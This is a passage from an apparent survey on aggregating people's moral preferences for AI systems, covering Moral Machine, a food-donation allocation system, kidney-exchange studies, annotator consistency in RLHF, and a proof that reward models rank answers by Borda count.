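The researchers first tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, 10 features and five options, they held one Borda vote among the true models and another among the learned ones. The two votes had the same winner 84.3 percent of the time when each voter had answered 30 comparisons, and 92.4 percent of the time when each had answered 100. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, the winners matched 74.6 percent of the time.

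The real data had fewer answers per person than any of these. Fourteen answers cannot determine 23 weights, because many different sets of weights fit them equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 may be too few for very accurate models of individuals. They expect much of the noise to cancel across so many people, and point to later research that improved predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution.

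A separate test measured the loss from averaging by comparing the averaged model's winner with the winner of a Borda vote among the individual models. On simulated voters, the two matched up to 93.9 percent of the time, and they matched more often as the number of voters grew. On 3,000 test dilemmas with the Moral Machine models, they matched 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten.

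These last figures measure how often the averaged model agrees with a vote among the learned models, not how often the system does what people want. Any mistakes in the learning affect both the averaged model and the vote. The researchers point out that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test dilemmas. The simulated voters also made agreement easier, because their weights were scattered around a common centre, with no opposing camps.

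The paper also acknowledges weaknesses in its inputs. Website visitors may have known little about the problem or answered in haste. The features include gender and profession, which arguably should not decide who lives, and leave out how likely and how severe the harm would be. In the kidney study, people at least had a say in which features to include.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Several of the same researchers also worked on a system with far fewer voters, who had a direct interest in the result. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations that can use it, such as food pantries and shelters, and volunteers deliver it. Staff made the matches by hand, and on a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. They often chose a convenient recipient, and 20 percent of the recipient organisations received 70 percent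 of the donations.

The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would reduce this workload and spread the food more fairly. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so short drives for volunteers tend to mean less food for poorer neighbourhoods. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) asked the people involved to settle this trade-off between short drives and fairness.

The researchers recruited 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donors. The study lasted a year, and 15 participants completed every individual session. All but one were white. Even in this participatory project, the researchers had to decide who would get a vote. The people who eat the food did not take part, partly because the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so the staff of recipient organisations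 spoke for them.

The features came from earlier interviews with stakeholders about what makes an allocation fair. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which reuses the data, lists eight: travel time, the size of the recipient organisation, access to food in its neighbourhood, median household income, the poverty rate, weeks since its last donation, the number of donations it had received in three months, and whether the donation was of a common type.

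Each participant built two models. For the first, they compared pairs of possible recipients, and software learned weights from their choices, much as in the Moral Machine system. For the second, they wrote their own rule by giving points to each feature. The researchers hoped that using both methods would help people think, since a participant could form a view while comparing cases, write it down, and then test it on new cases. Participants then saw examples of both models' decisions and chose the model that represented them better. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and according to Noothigattu and colleagues, the learned models predicted people's choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy.

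When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the hundreds of possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. A few dozen models can vote on each donation as it comes in, so the system doesn't need to average them first. A dispatcher makes the final decision after seeing the top recommendations, each with its Borda score, its average rank among each group of stakeholders, and the features that make it stand out.

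When tested on the nonprofit's past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the combined algorithm and thought it was fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. The participants were a small group of volunteers, most of whom had spent months on the project, so their views are weak evidence of how outsiders would see the algorithm. Lee and colleagues also found that the way people build a model may influence the beliefs it records. If so, a participant's vote could depend on whether they chose the learned model or the one they wrote by hand.

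### Why Borda tolerates prediction errors

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is simple and copes well with errors in the voters' models. The claim about errors rests on a theorem in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), by Kahng and four other members of the team. They studied which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true ones, assuming that errors are independent across voters and that small mistakes are more common than large ones. The Borda count is robust in this sense as long as the true scores are not too close. A large family of other rules, including ranked pairs, is not robust because these rules follow the pairwise majorities whenever those contain no cycle.

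For example, suppose 100 people rank ten options, with 55 placing a directly above b and the other 45 placing b first and a last. If the models reverse neighbouring options a fifth of the time but never confuse first with last, they will predict that 11 of the 55 prefer b. The predicted vote is then 56 to 44 for b, although a majority prefers a. More voters would not help, because the errors occur mainly among people who rank a and b close together.

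Under the Borda count, b leads a by 350 points on the true rankings, because 45 people give b nine points more than a and 55 give it one point less. On the predicted rankings, b leads by 372 points. The Borda count gives little weight to narrow preferences, so losing some of them barely changes the lead.

However, the theorem only shows that Borda on predictions agrees with Borda on people's true preferences. For someone who thinks a should win because most people prefer it, the rule reliably gives the wrong answer. The kidney data contained a mild case, in which the patient with the higher score narrowly lost the direct vote. It also matters that the models' errors are independent. If every model makes the same mistake, for instance because the features omit something people care about, no voting rule can correct it.

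### What averaging does to a minority

The Moral Machine system settled real disagreement by averaging weights, without using the Borda count. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what happens to a minority under that method. They imagined a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same weights and the minority is a share α < 1/2 of the population. Each group's weights are represented by a vector of length one, since only the vector's direction affects how the options rank. The system averages the two vectors in proportion to group size.

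If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, two arrows agree on a share of comparisons equal to

1 − (angle between them) / 180°

Feffer and colleagues are interested in disputed cases, where the majority and minority groups want different things. The minority wins a share of these disputes equal to the angle between the average and the majority, divided by the angle between the two groups.

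Suppose, for example, that options differ in how far they protect pedestrians over passengers and the young over the old. Seventy percent of people care only about protecting pedestrians, with weights (1, 0). The other 30 percent lean towards passengers and care more about the young, with weights (−0.5, 0.87). The average is (0.55, 0.26), which is about 25 degrees from the majority's weights. The two groups' weights are 120 degrees apart, so the minority wins about 25/120, or 21 percent, of the disputes. The table repeats the calculation for other angles, with the minority still at 30 percent.

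| Angle between the groups | Comparisons in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | All comparisons that go the minority's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 76% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 63% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 47% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 27% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | 10% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's, which shortens the average arrow without changing its direction.

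The minority in this example would do even worse under an ordinary majority vote on each dilemma, because it would lose every dispute. With two options, a Borda vote is a majority vote, so the accuracy figure of 98.2 percent measures how often averaging agreed with the majority of the learned models. A system can therefore score very well on that test even if a minority loses almost every dispute.

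The minority does worse if people answer strategically. In the example, the majority could report the weights (0.93, −0.37), pretending to favour the old when it is indifferent to age. The average then becomes (0.5, 0), which has the same direction as the majority's true view, and the minority wins no disputes. Lying would gain the minority almost nothing here, because the majority can find a reply of this kind to any report the minority makes. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the game has a stable outcome in pure strategies (one in which neither group can gain by changing its report). If the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, there is no such outcome.

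Feffer and colleagues argue informally that individuals can vote strategically without conspiring, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to Moral Machine were unlikely to know this, and they answered random dilemmas rather than reporting weights directly. Strategic voting is more plausible among the stakeholders of a food charity, who know one another's interests and can write their own rules. The food charity's system used Borda, but Feffer and colleagues note that switching to Borda does not necessarily remove the problem.

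The alternatives that Feffer and colleagues consider also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight gives neither group a reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following the weights of one person picked at random is proportional and gives no one a reason to lie, but it leaves a great deal to chance and ignores everyone else. They doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values, and would add ways for people to debate them.

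### A reply: averaging angles

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes the angular mean, which partly corrects the problem with averaging voters' weights. The angular mean is the direction that minimises the average squared angle to the voters' directions. With two groups 120 degrees apart and a minority of 30 percent, it lies 36 degrees from the majority's direction, so the minority wins exactly 30 percent of the disputes.

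Their main theorem covers any number of groups. Under the same assumption about how options vary, the share of comparisons on which the angular mean agrees with a group is at least that group's share of the population. This standard is weaker than the one Feffer and colleagues applied, because it counts comparisons on which everybody agrees. In the example, plain averaging also meets this standard at 120 degrees, where it agrees with a 30 percent minority on 47 percent of all comparisons, but fails to meet it at 150 degrees.

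The theorem assumes that people report their weights honestly. In the example, the majority could still get the outcome it wants by exaggerating more, reporting a direction about 51 degrees from its true view instead of 22. The reply therefore answers the complaint about proportionality but not the one about strategy.

Baharav and colleagues also tested the methods on data from both systems. The average angle between two people was 62 degrees in the food donation data, which had 19 voters, and 21 degrees in the Moral Machine data. People agreed enough that the ordinary average and the angular mean almost coincided, differing by about one degree for food donations and 0.03 degrees for Moral Machine. Under every method they tried, even the least satisfied voter fared far better than the standard requires.

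One experiment used only two features from each dataset, chosen to increase disagreement among voters. On the Moral Machine version, plain averaging gave the least satisfied voter 0.4 times the required agreement, and the angular mean gave 1.9 times. But each of the 137 voters was entitled to agreement on less than one percent of comparisons, so the improvement was only from about 0.3 percent to 1.4 percent of comparisons. The guarantee is worth little to someone with unusual views, though it is valuable to a large bloc with identical views.

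The Borda count did better on that version, at 4.5 times the requirement, though it often fell below the standard when the researchers selected small samples of sharply divided voters. The best method, at 30 times the requirement, was a variant that ranks the options one at a time and, after each choice, reduces the weight of the voters who contributed most to it. This variant doesn't produce a fixed list of weights that a car could store, but a system like the one in Pittsburgh, which holds a new vote for every donation, could use it in place of Borda.

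The Moral Machine data can't show that the danger to minorities is mostly theoretical, because the 137 voters are countries. Baharav and colleagues pooled all the answers from each country and fitted one list of weights to them, which removed any disagreement between people in the same country before the angles were measured. Measuring that disagreement would take a reliable model of each person, and most visitors to the website answered too few questions to fit one.

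## Whether survey answers measure stable moral preferences

Each person in the Duke kidney survey answered twice as many questions as a typical Moral Machine visitor, and the cases were much simpler. These answers are enough to estimate how people's preferences differ, but they don't show that people would give the same answers a week later, or that they wanted to choose between the patients at all. Any aggregation rule assumes both, and several members of the Duke group later tested these assumptions.

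### New weights for every donor

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, went back to the 289 people's answers and dropped the assumption that one set of scores could stand for everyone. The replacement was a model that economists use to estimate demand for products such as cars. In this model, the value a person places on giving a patient the kidney is

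β₁ · (patient is 30) + β₂ · (rarely drinks) + β₃ · (no cancer) + random error

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't. The weights β vary from person to person along a bell curve, and Freedman estimated the curve's centre and spread. One set of weights has to account for all 28 of a person's answers. Someone who always favours the 70-year-old therefore counts as a person with unusual weights. In the original pooled fit, each of those choices was just another surprising vote.

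Whenever a new patient-donor pair joins the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights from the curve and uses it to score everyone who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights do not represent the donor's own views. The algorithm still chooses only among matchings of the largest possible size. This resembles following one randomly chosen person, which Feffer and colleagues considered as a way to protect minorities, except that the algorithm draws new weights for each donor. Over many transplants, a view held by a tenth of the population determines about a tenth of the scoring.

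Freedman measured success by the rank of each recipient's type among the eight patient types, according to the drawn weights, with 1 the best and 8 the worst. Over 50 runs of five simulated years, the median rank was 3.24 with new weights drawn each time, 3.66 with the original single set of scores, and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. All three versions matched about 62 percent of patients. Under the single set of scores, young, healthy light drinkers almost always got a match. Drawing new weights each time still favoured the popular types, but by less.

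The better ranks were close to guaranteed, because the algorithm is designed to satisfy the same draws used to evaluate it. The more even treatment of patients is more meaningful, but it is an improvement only if the curve describes lasting differences between people. The curve is based on answers from a single short session in which participants could not decline to choose.

### People who would rather flip a coin

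In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people 15 questions about pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 62 people could choose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient, while another group of 60 had to pick one.

| | Could flip a coin | Had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the more popular patient | 581 | 751 |
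| Votes for the less popular patient | 74 | 149 |
| Coin flips | 275 | not offered |

Almost 30 percent of the answers in the first group were coin flips. Dropping them gives the more popular patient 89 percent of the remaining votes, while counting each as half a vote for each patient gives 77 percent. People who had to choose gave that patient 83 percent, and the differences from both results are too large to be chance. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the would-be coin flips became votes for the more popular patient when people had to choose.

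McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. They can see which way the difference points, and they don't think it should decide who gets a kidney. A forced choice records only the first of these judgments. (The drinkers in the original survey were much further apart, so fewer of its participants may have wanted a coin.)

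Researchers used a larger survey, with 132 people in each group and 40 pairs per person, to study why people flip. They tested five separate rules, which predict that a person flips when the two patients are about equal in value, when they are very unequal, when both are poor candidates, when both are good ones, or when neither is better on every attribute. Among the 106 people who flipped at least once, the rule about equal value fitted best for 29 and the rule about two good candidates for 22. A small neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip, fitted best for another 30. These results are rough because the researchers had only 20 answers per person to fit each model and 20 to test it, but no single rule came close to covering everyone.

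Counting a coin flip as half a vote for each side makes sense for people who think the patients are equal, but less sense for someone who flips because they think both patients deserve the kidney and do not want to be the one who turns either away.

### The same question, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people the same kidney allocation questions. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of those pairs appeared in every session (twice per session in the larger study), with the patients' sides and the order of their attributes shuffled. Many people dropped out, so the analysis covers the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who answered at least 300 questions.

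In the larger study, the patients differed in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly dependents they had, how long they had waited, how many hours they could work after the transplant, and how obese they were. The researchers measured stability as the share of repeats in which a person made the choice they made most often. A person who never changed their choice would score 100 percent, while one who answered at random would score about 59 percent over 20 repeats, because random answers usually favor one option slightly.

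| Repeated pair | Split of all answers | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99 to 1, or more lopsided | 99.0 to 99.6% |
| Contested pair 1 | 63 to 37 | 85.8% |
| Contested pair 2 | 53 to 47 | 86.4% |
| Contested pair 3 | 72 to 28 | 87.9% |

Only five of the 52 people answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

Most of the disagreement on the pair that split 53 to 47 reflects real differences of opinion rather than this wavering. Based on the average stability and its spread, two answers from the same person would differ about one time in five, while two answers from different people would differ about half the time.

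Another test in the same paper makes people look less consistent than they are. The researchers trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed 80 percent of the time on average, and models of two different people agreed 73 percent of the time. This gap is misleadingly small because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the session models were trained on 60 at most. Even simulated respondents who always followed a fixed rule reached only 89 percent agreement from one session to the next.

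Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the contested pairs, they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds instead of six. Misclicks are also unlikely, because participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 percent of the time. People wavered most when the weights fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar scores. Part of that link is automatic, since wavering on a pair pulls the fitted scores together, but it makes sense that people change their minds when the choice is close.

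Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients could alternate between them without any change in values. They also see a difficulty for anyone fitting a model, because people answer least reliably on close calls, the questions that best show where one consideration starts to outweigh another. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) added a measure of how stable participants' answers were to models trained on the Duke group's repeated-session data. This helped little with prediction, with accuracy rising or falling by less than one percentage point.

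### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024. Each person said which facts about a patient should matter and then talked through three pairs of patients. The researchers built one pair from attributes the person had named. The other two pairs had divided people in the repeated-session study, and they divided the interviewees too, by 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

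Half of the people interviewed used at least one attribute in a way that a weighted sum, like those in the Moral Machine models, can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, whereas a weighted sum gives the first and second dependent equal weight. Some ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others thought that dependents mattered only if they were young, which makes the weight of one attribute depend on another. When a choice was hard, some people set aside small differences and decided by one important attribute, while others counted points for each patient.

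The original kidney survey could not have revealed the thresholds, because each of its attributes had only two values.

As they spoke, four of the 20 people also changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant, and six were unsure of their judgments. One said that working hours should not matter, then used them in a hard case as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Another chose a patient who had a dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

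A simple model can predict people's choices well even when it misses their reasoning. In the repeated-session study, flexible models trained on one person's answers predicted about 90 percent of that person's choices. But most of the pairs were random combinations, and in many of them one patient was probably clearly the stronger candidate, so a model could predict the choice even with a wrong account of the reasoning. Such errors would matter more when the choice was close. The interviews are also limited, because people's explanations may not describe how they decided and each person was asked about only three pairs.

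Keswani and colleagues argue that an aggregate of individual models cannot represent a population if those models are wrong. They suggest learning from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue before agreeing on a policy. Many people changed their minds during a single interview, so an assembly might well reach different conclusions from a survey of the same people. If it did, someone would have to decide whether the algorithm should follow the assembly or the survey.

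### Ratings with no preference behind them

In April 2026, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues raised the same problem for language models in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that researchers have worked hard on how to combine annotators' answers but should first ask whether those answers are preferences. They describe a range from stable preferences, through constructed preferences that people form on the spot from the wording and whatever comes to mind, to non-attitudes, which people produce only because someone asked. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions had little to do with their own earlier answers. Some answers also reflect measurement failure, as when an annotator has not read the reply.

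Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35 points. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures and one as a real but unsettled preference.

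These numbers do not measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected cases where the ratings conflicted. The labels also depend on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a preference about the material. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were labeled non-attitudes, but this result largely follows from the researchers' assumption that nobody has real preferences about a greeting.

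They also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers judged three pairs of requests to be the same apart from wording. In 71 percent of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17 percent they were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

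The researchers claim that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. The less consistent half rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and the researchers report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. In simulations, drawing five-person panels only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed 11. Some of these changes would probably occur with any half of the annotators.

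"Inconsistency" here means how much a person's ratings vary across different requests on the same theme, compared with random sets of requests, rather than whether the person changed their answers. An annotator who separates mild questions about a dangerous subject from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent, and would also give lower ratings on average than someone who rates everything on that subject as harmful. The 13 points may partly reflect a difference in values. If so, filtering out these annotators as a quality control measure would remove the votes of more permissive people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

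### From kidney patients to chatbot replies

The finding about close calls probably applies to annotators too, since two replies to the same prompt can be hard to tell apart. The coin-flip result should apply wherever annotators have to pick a winner. An annotator with no other reason to prefer either reply might choose one because it is slightly more polite, without thinking that politeness matters much. The training data then contains a vote for politeness, just as the kidney data contains votes against a fourth drink.

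The rates of reversal in Boerstler and colleagues' study do not carry over to annotators. The study included some pairs chosen to be contested and let participants decide what should count, whereas annotators usually follow written instructions. An annotator who applies those instructions faithfully may be very consistent without expressing any personal preference, and one who gives a different answer the second time may have misapplied a rule rather than wavered about values.

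Instructions also create a problem that repeated questions cannot reveal. If they ask for the more helpful reply, one annotator may look for information and another for emotional support. Each can apply their own reading consistently for months, and their disagreement will look like a conflict of values when it is really a difference over what a word means. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing such words with concrete criteria and examples, and interviewing annotators about how they understand the task. (The kidney interviews found a milder version of this, in which people who gave weight to waiting time did so because it showed urgency, because it showed how long the patient had suffered, or because they thought it fair to serve people in order.)

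Annotators also judge far more varied material than participants in the kidney studies. Those studies describe a patient with three to six facts, which researchers can vary systematically to estimate how much weight a person gives each one. An annotator may judge a historical date, a poem and advice about a divorce in the same hour, and consistent judgment on one is weak evidence of consistent judgment on the others. Some of these comparisons are easier than allocating kidneys, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is plainly better. Other comparisons give people less reason to prefer either reply, since few people care how a chatbot returns a greeting, whereas everyone can see why it matters who gets a kidney.

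### When noisy answers are good enough

A defender of current practice can accept most of this and reply that no single answer has to be reliable, because inconsistencies average out over many judgments and the reward model still learns what people prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this view in order to dispute it.

The kidney results give this view some support. Suppose that 54 of 100 people prefer patient A to patient B, and that everyone answers against their own preference 14 percent of the time, about the average for the contested pairs. A can then expect about 53 votes, 46.4 from people who prefer A and 6.4 from people who prefer B. A still wins, but by a smaller margin, and the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores falls from 0.16 to 0.12. That would not change a tie-break between kidney patients, but a language model trained on the smaller gap would lean towards the preferred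 answer a little less than it should.

But suppose that A's supporters answer against their preference 20 percent of the time and B's supporters only 7 percent. The average is still 14 percent, but A now gets about 46 votes and loses. Pooling therefore works only if the errors do not all favor the same side, and an average rate of reversal does not show whether they do. Boerstler and colleagues make the related point that, with this much wavering, it is hard to be sure the group prefers the patient who came out ahead in the pair that split 53 to 47.

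The harm ratings contain an example of each situation. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22 percent of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences cancelled out. For the two reactor requests, 24 percent of annotators did so, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the requests really are equivalent, the wording moved people in the same direction, and a model trained on the pooled ratings would learn to treat one version as less dangerous.

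Forcing respondents to choose also biases the results. In the kidney study, most of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient. Anyone who saw only the forced answers would conclude that nearly everyone wants to penalise a fourth weekly drink, and surveying a million people would not remove this bias.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items to check consistency would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Repeated items show which people change their answers, but they don't reveal a bias that affects a person's answers the same way every time. To detect a bias that respondents share, researchers have to change the question, for instance by rewording it, swapping the order of the options, or letting people decline to choose.

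## The proof that reward models rank answers by Borda count

Even careful, consistent annotators would disagree with one another, but a reward model gives each answer only one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that under idealised conditions these scores rank the answers exactly as the Borda count does. Developers don't have to choose the Borda count, because it follows from the loss function they already use.

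### Hidden context

The proof covers differences between people and any other hidden context, which is Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects a comparison but that the reward model does not receive. The annotator's identity is the obvious example. Hidden context also includes the annotator's instructions, when developers merge comparisons that they collected for different purposes, and even a passing mood, which can change how much someone likes an answer.

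In their model, u(a, z) is the value of answer a in context z. An annotator in that context always chooses the answer with the higher value, and picks at random if the values are equal. Since the reward model never receives z, all it can learn about two answers is

q(a, b) = the share of comparisons with b that a wins

If q(a, b) is 0.65, perhaps 65 percent of people always choose a over b, or perhaps everyone chooses a over b 65 percent of the time. Asking the same person the same question repeatedly, as Boerstler and colleagues did with questions about kidney patients, would distinguish these cases, but a dataset of anonymous comparisons doesn't.

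### The theorem

The result has three conditions:

- There are unlimited comparisons, so q(a, b) is exact for every pair.
- Every pair of answers is equally likely to come up.
- Each answer can have any score, whatever scores the others have.

In practice, reward model training meets these conditions only roughly, because annotators see a tiny fraction of the possible answers and one neural network has to compute every score from the text.

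With n answers, the Borda count of an answer is its average share of wins,

BC(a) = (1/n) · sum over all answers b of q(a, b)

where q(a, a), the comparison of an answer with itself, counts as one half. The theorem is that, for the scores r that minimise the logistic loss,

r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b)

### The proof, step by step

Take two answers a and c, and write d for the gap r(a) − r(c). In a share q(a, c) of their comparisons a is the chosen answer, and in the rest it is c. The average loss on this pair is therefore

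loss = −q(a, c) · log σ(d) − (1 − q(a, c)) · log σ(−d)

Next, find how the loss changes as r(a) rises. The slope of −log σ(d) is σ(d) − 1, and the slope of −log σ(−d) is σ(d). Weighting each by its share and adding them gives

slope = σ(d) − q(a, c)

This is the share of wins that the model predicts for a, minus the share that a really has.

The score r(a) appears in one such term for each of the other answers, and the terms have equal weight because every pair is equally common. At the minimum, no small change in r(a) can reduce the total loss, so the slopes must add up to zero. This is the first-order condition:

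sum over c ≠ a of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c ≠ a of q(a, c)

In other words, each answer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. The predictions for a single pair can still be wrong, as the example with 23 voters shows. C won 65 percent of its comparisons with A and 43 percent of those with B, which adds up to 108. The fitted model predicts 57 and 51 percent, which are wrong by eight points in opposite directions and so also add up to 108.

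To get from totals to an order, add one half to each side for the comparison of a with itself. The right side becomes n · BC(a). The left side becomes F(r(a)), where

F(t) = sum over all answers c of σ(t − r(c))

F is the same function for every answer, and it always increases with t because each of its terms does. One answer therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count, which completes the proof.

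This proof is a shortened version of one by Halpern and colleagues, which also allows for a small penalty on large scores. Without a penalty, an answer that wins every comparison has no best score, because raising its score always reduces the loss. The penalty adds a term to F that also increases with t, so the order still matches the Borda count.

The proof does not assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The shares q(a, b) can come from any mixture of opinions, including one with a majority cycle.

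### What the totals conceal

Under these conditions, the win totals completely determine the scores, so two groups with very different opinions can produce the same reward model. For example, the original 23 voters, whose majorities form a cycle, produce the same reward model as another 23 people, of whom 12 rank the options CBA, ten rank them ABC and one ranks them BCA.

| | Original group | New group |
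|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12–11 | 10–13 |
| B against C | 13–10 | 11–12 |
| C against A | 15–8 | 13–10 |
| Total wins for A, B, C | 20, 24, 25 | 20, 24, 25 |

The new group has no cycle. C beats both A and B, but almost everyone belongs to one of two camps with opposite rankings, and ten people put C last. The totals are the same, so the fitted scores are too: 0 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.29 for C.

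Bühlmann and Huber proved in 1963 that if the players' win totals contain all the information in the data about their strengths, the model of the contest has to be Bradley–Terry. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, explain this result using a cycle in which each of three players beats the next. Reversing all three results gives every player one new win and takes one away, so the totals stay the same.

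Many voting rules give points according to an option's position in each voter's ranking. Plurality voting, for example, gives one point for first place and nothing for the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is, up to rescaling, the only rule of this kind that can be computed from anonymous comparisons. Two annotators with the rankings BAC and CAB split every pair one to one, and so do two annotators with the rankings ABC and CBA. The comparisons are identical, even though both annotators rank A second in the first case and B second in the other. Developers could still use other rules that need only the pairwise totals, such as counting majority contests won, but they would have to choose them deliberately.

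### From chess to chatbots

The equation at the centre of the proof comes from a method for ranking chess players that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed in 1929. Tournament organisers usually had every player meet every other player equally often and ranked them by games won, as Zermelo explains at the start of *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English translation 2001). Counting wins is less fair when some players have faced harder opponents than others, so Zermelo gave each player a "playing strength" and chose the strengths that made the results most probable.

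Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, derives Zermelo's equation in modern notation. With p for strength, as in the original form of the Bradley–Terry model, it is

p_i = (games i won) / ( sum over j of (games between i and j) / (p_i + p_j) )

Multiplying both sides by the denominator turns this into

sum over j of (games between i and j) · p_i / (p_i + p_j) = games i won

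The left side is player i's expected number of wins, so this is the first-order condition again. If every pair of players has played equally often, the strengths rank the players by number of wins. Zermelo's method therefore agreed with counting wins wherever counting wins made sense. *Note—Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments* describes a general class of models of competition that also lead to ranking by number of wins.

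Few people noticed, and the field stayed mostly dormant for about 25 years, according to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* (which uses the paper's other common date). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation through later papers by Ford, Daniels and Jech, who all assumed that the model generated the results. They credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the modern theorem, which Siththaranjan and colleagues then restated for reward models.

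Jech thought the equation expressed a principle of fairness. Hamilton and colleagues report his argument that a team cannot claim from its results alone that it should have won more games than it did. They object that this overlooks luck in a short season. The objection makes sense for sport, where a team has some underlying ability that its record may misrepresent. When annotators with different values compare answers, it is less clear what an answer's record of wins could misrepresent.

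### Checking the kidney scores

The Duke kidney study provides a clean test of the identity on real answers. All 289 respondents judged all 28 pairs, so every pair came up equally often, and the main fit gave each of the eight patients a separate score. The number of comparisons was finite, but the proof needs unlimited comparisons only for claims about a wider population. For these 289 people, the scores had to rank the patients by the percentage of comparisons each won, and they did in Freedman and colleagues' results.

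The scores closely match the patients' win percentages as well as their order. For example, the 70-year-old light drinker in good health has a score of 0.070. Dividing 0.070 by the sum of the two scores in each pair gives predicted win rates of 7, 23 and 40 percent against the three higher-ranked patients and 66, 74, 86 and 96 percent against the four lower-ranked ones. These average 56.1 percent, exactly the share of comparisons that this patient won. The same calculation reproduces the other seven percentages to within about a tenth of a point.

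It also explains the one pair in which the scores and the majority disagreed, where this patient's share of the vote was 18 points below the prediction. Because the patient's actual and predicted shares must have the same total, the actual shares against the other six must exceed the predictions by a combined 18 points. The errors must offset each other in this way whenever one score per patient cannot reproduce every pair.

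Zermelo's method also needs the strengths to be finite. Newman's condition for this is that a chain of wins must lead from every player, here a patient, to every other. Every other patient beat the lowest-ranked one at least once, and the highest-ranked patient beat every other at least once. Fourteen respondents completed the chain by choosing the lowest-ranked patient over the highest-ranked one, and even if those answers were careless, they kept the top score finite relative to the bottom one.

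The kidney researchers called this calculation a way to aggregate moral judgments. Halpern and colleagues observe that people in reward training usually regard it as an estimate of hidden utilities. The scores are the same under either description, but the description affects what a team is likely to check. Someone who thinks they are measuring a quantity will worry about having too little data, while someone who knows they are holding a vote will also ask who the voters are.

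### When the ranking follows average benefit

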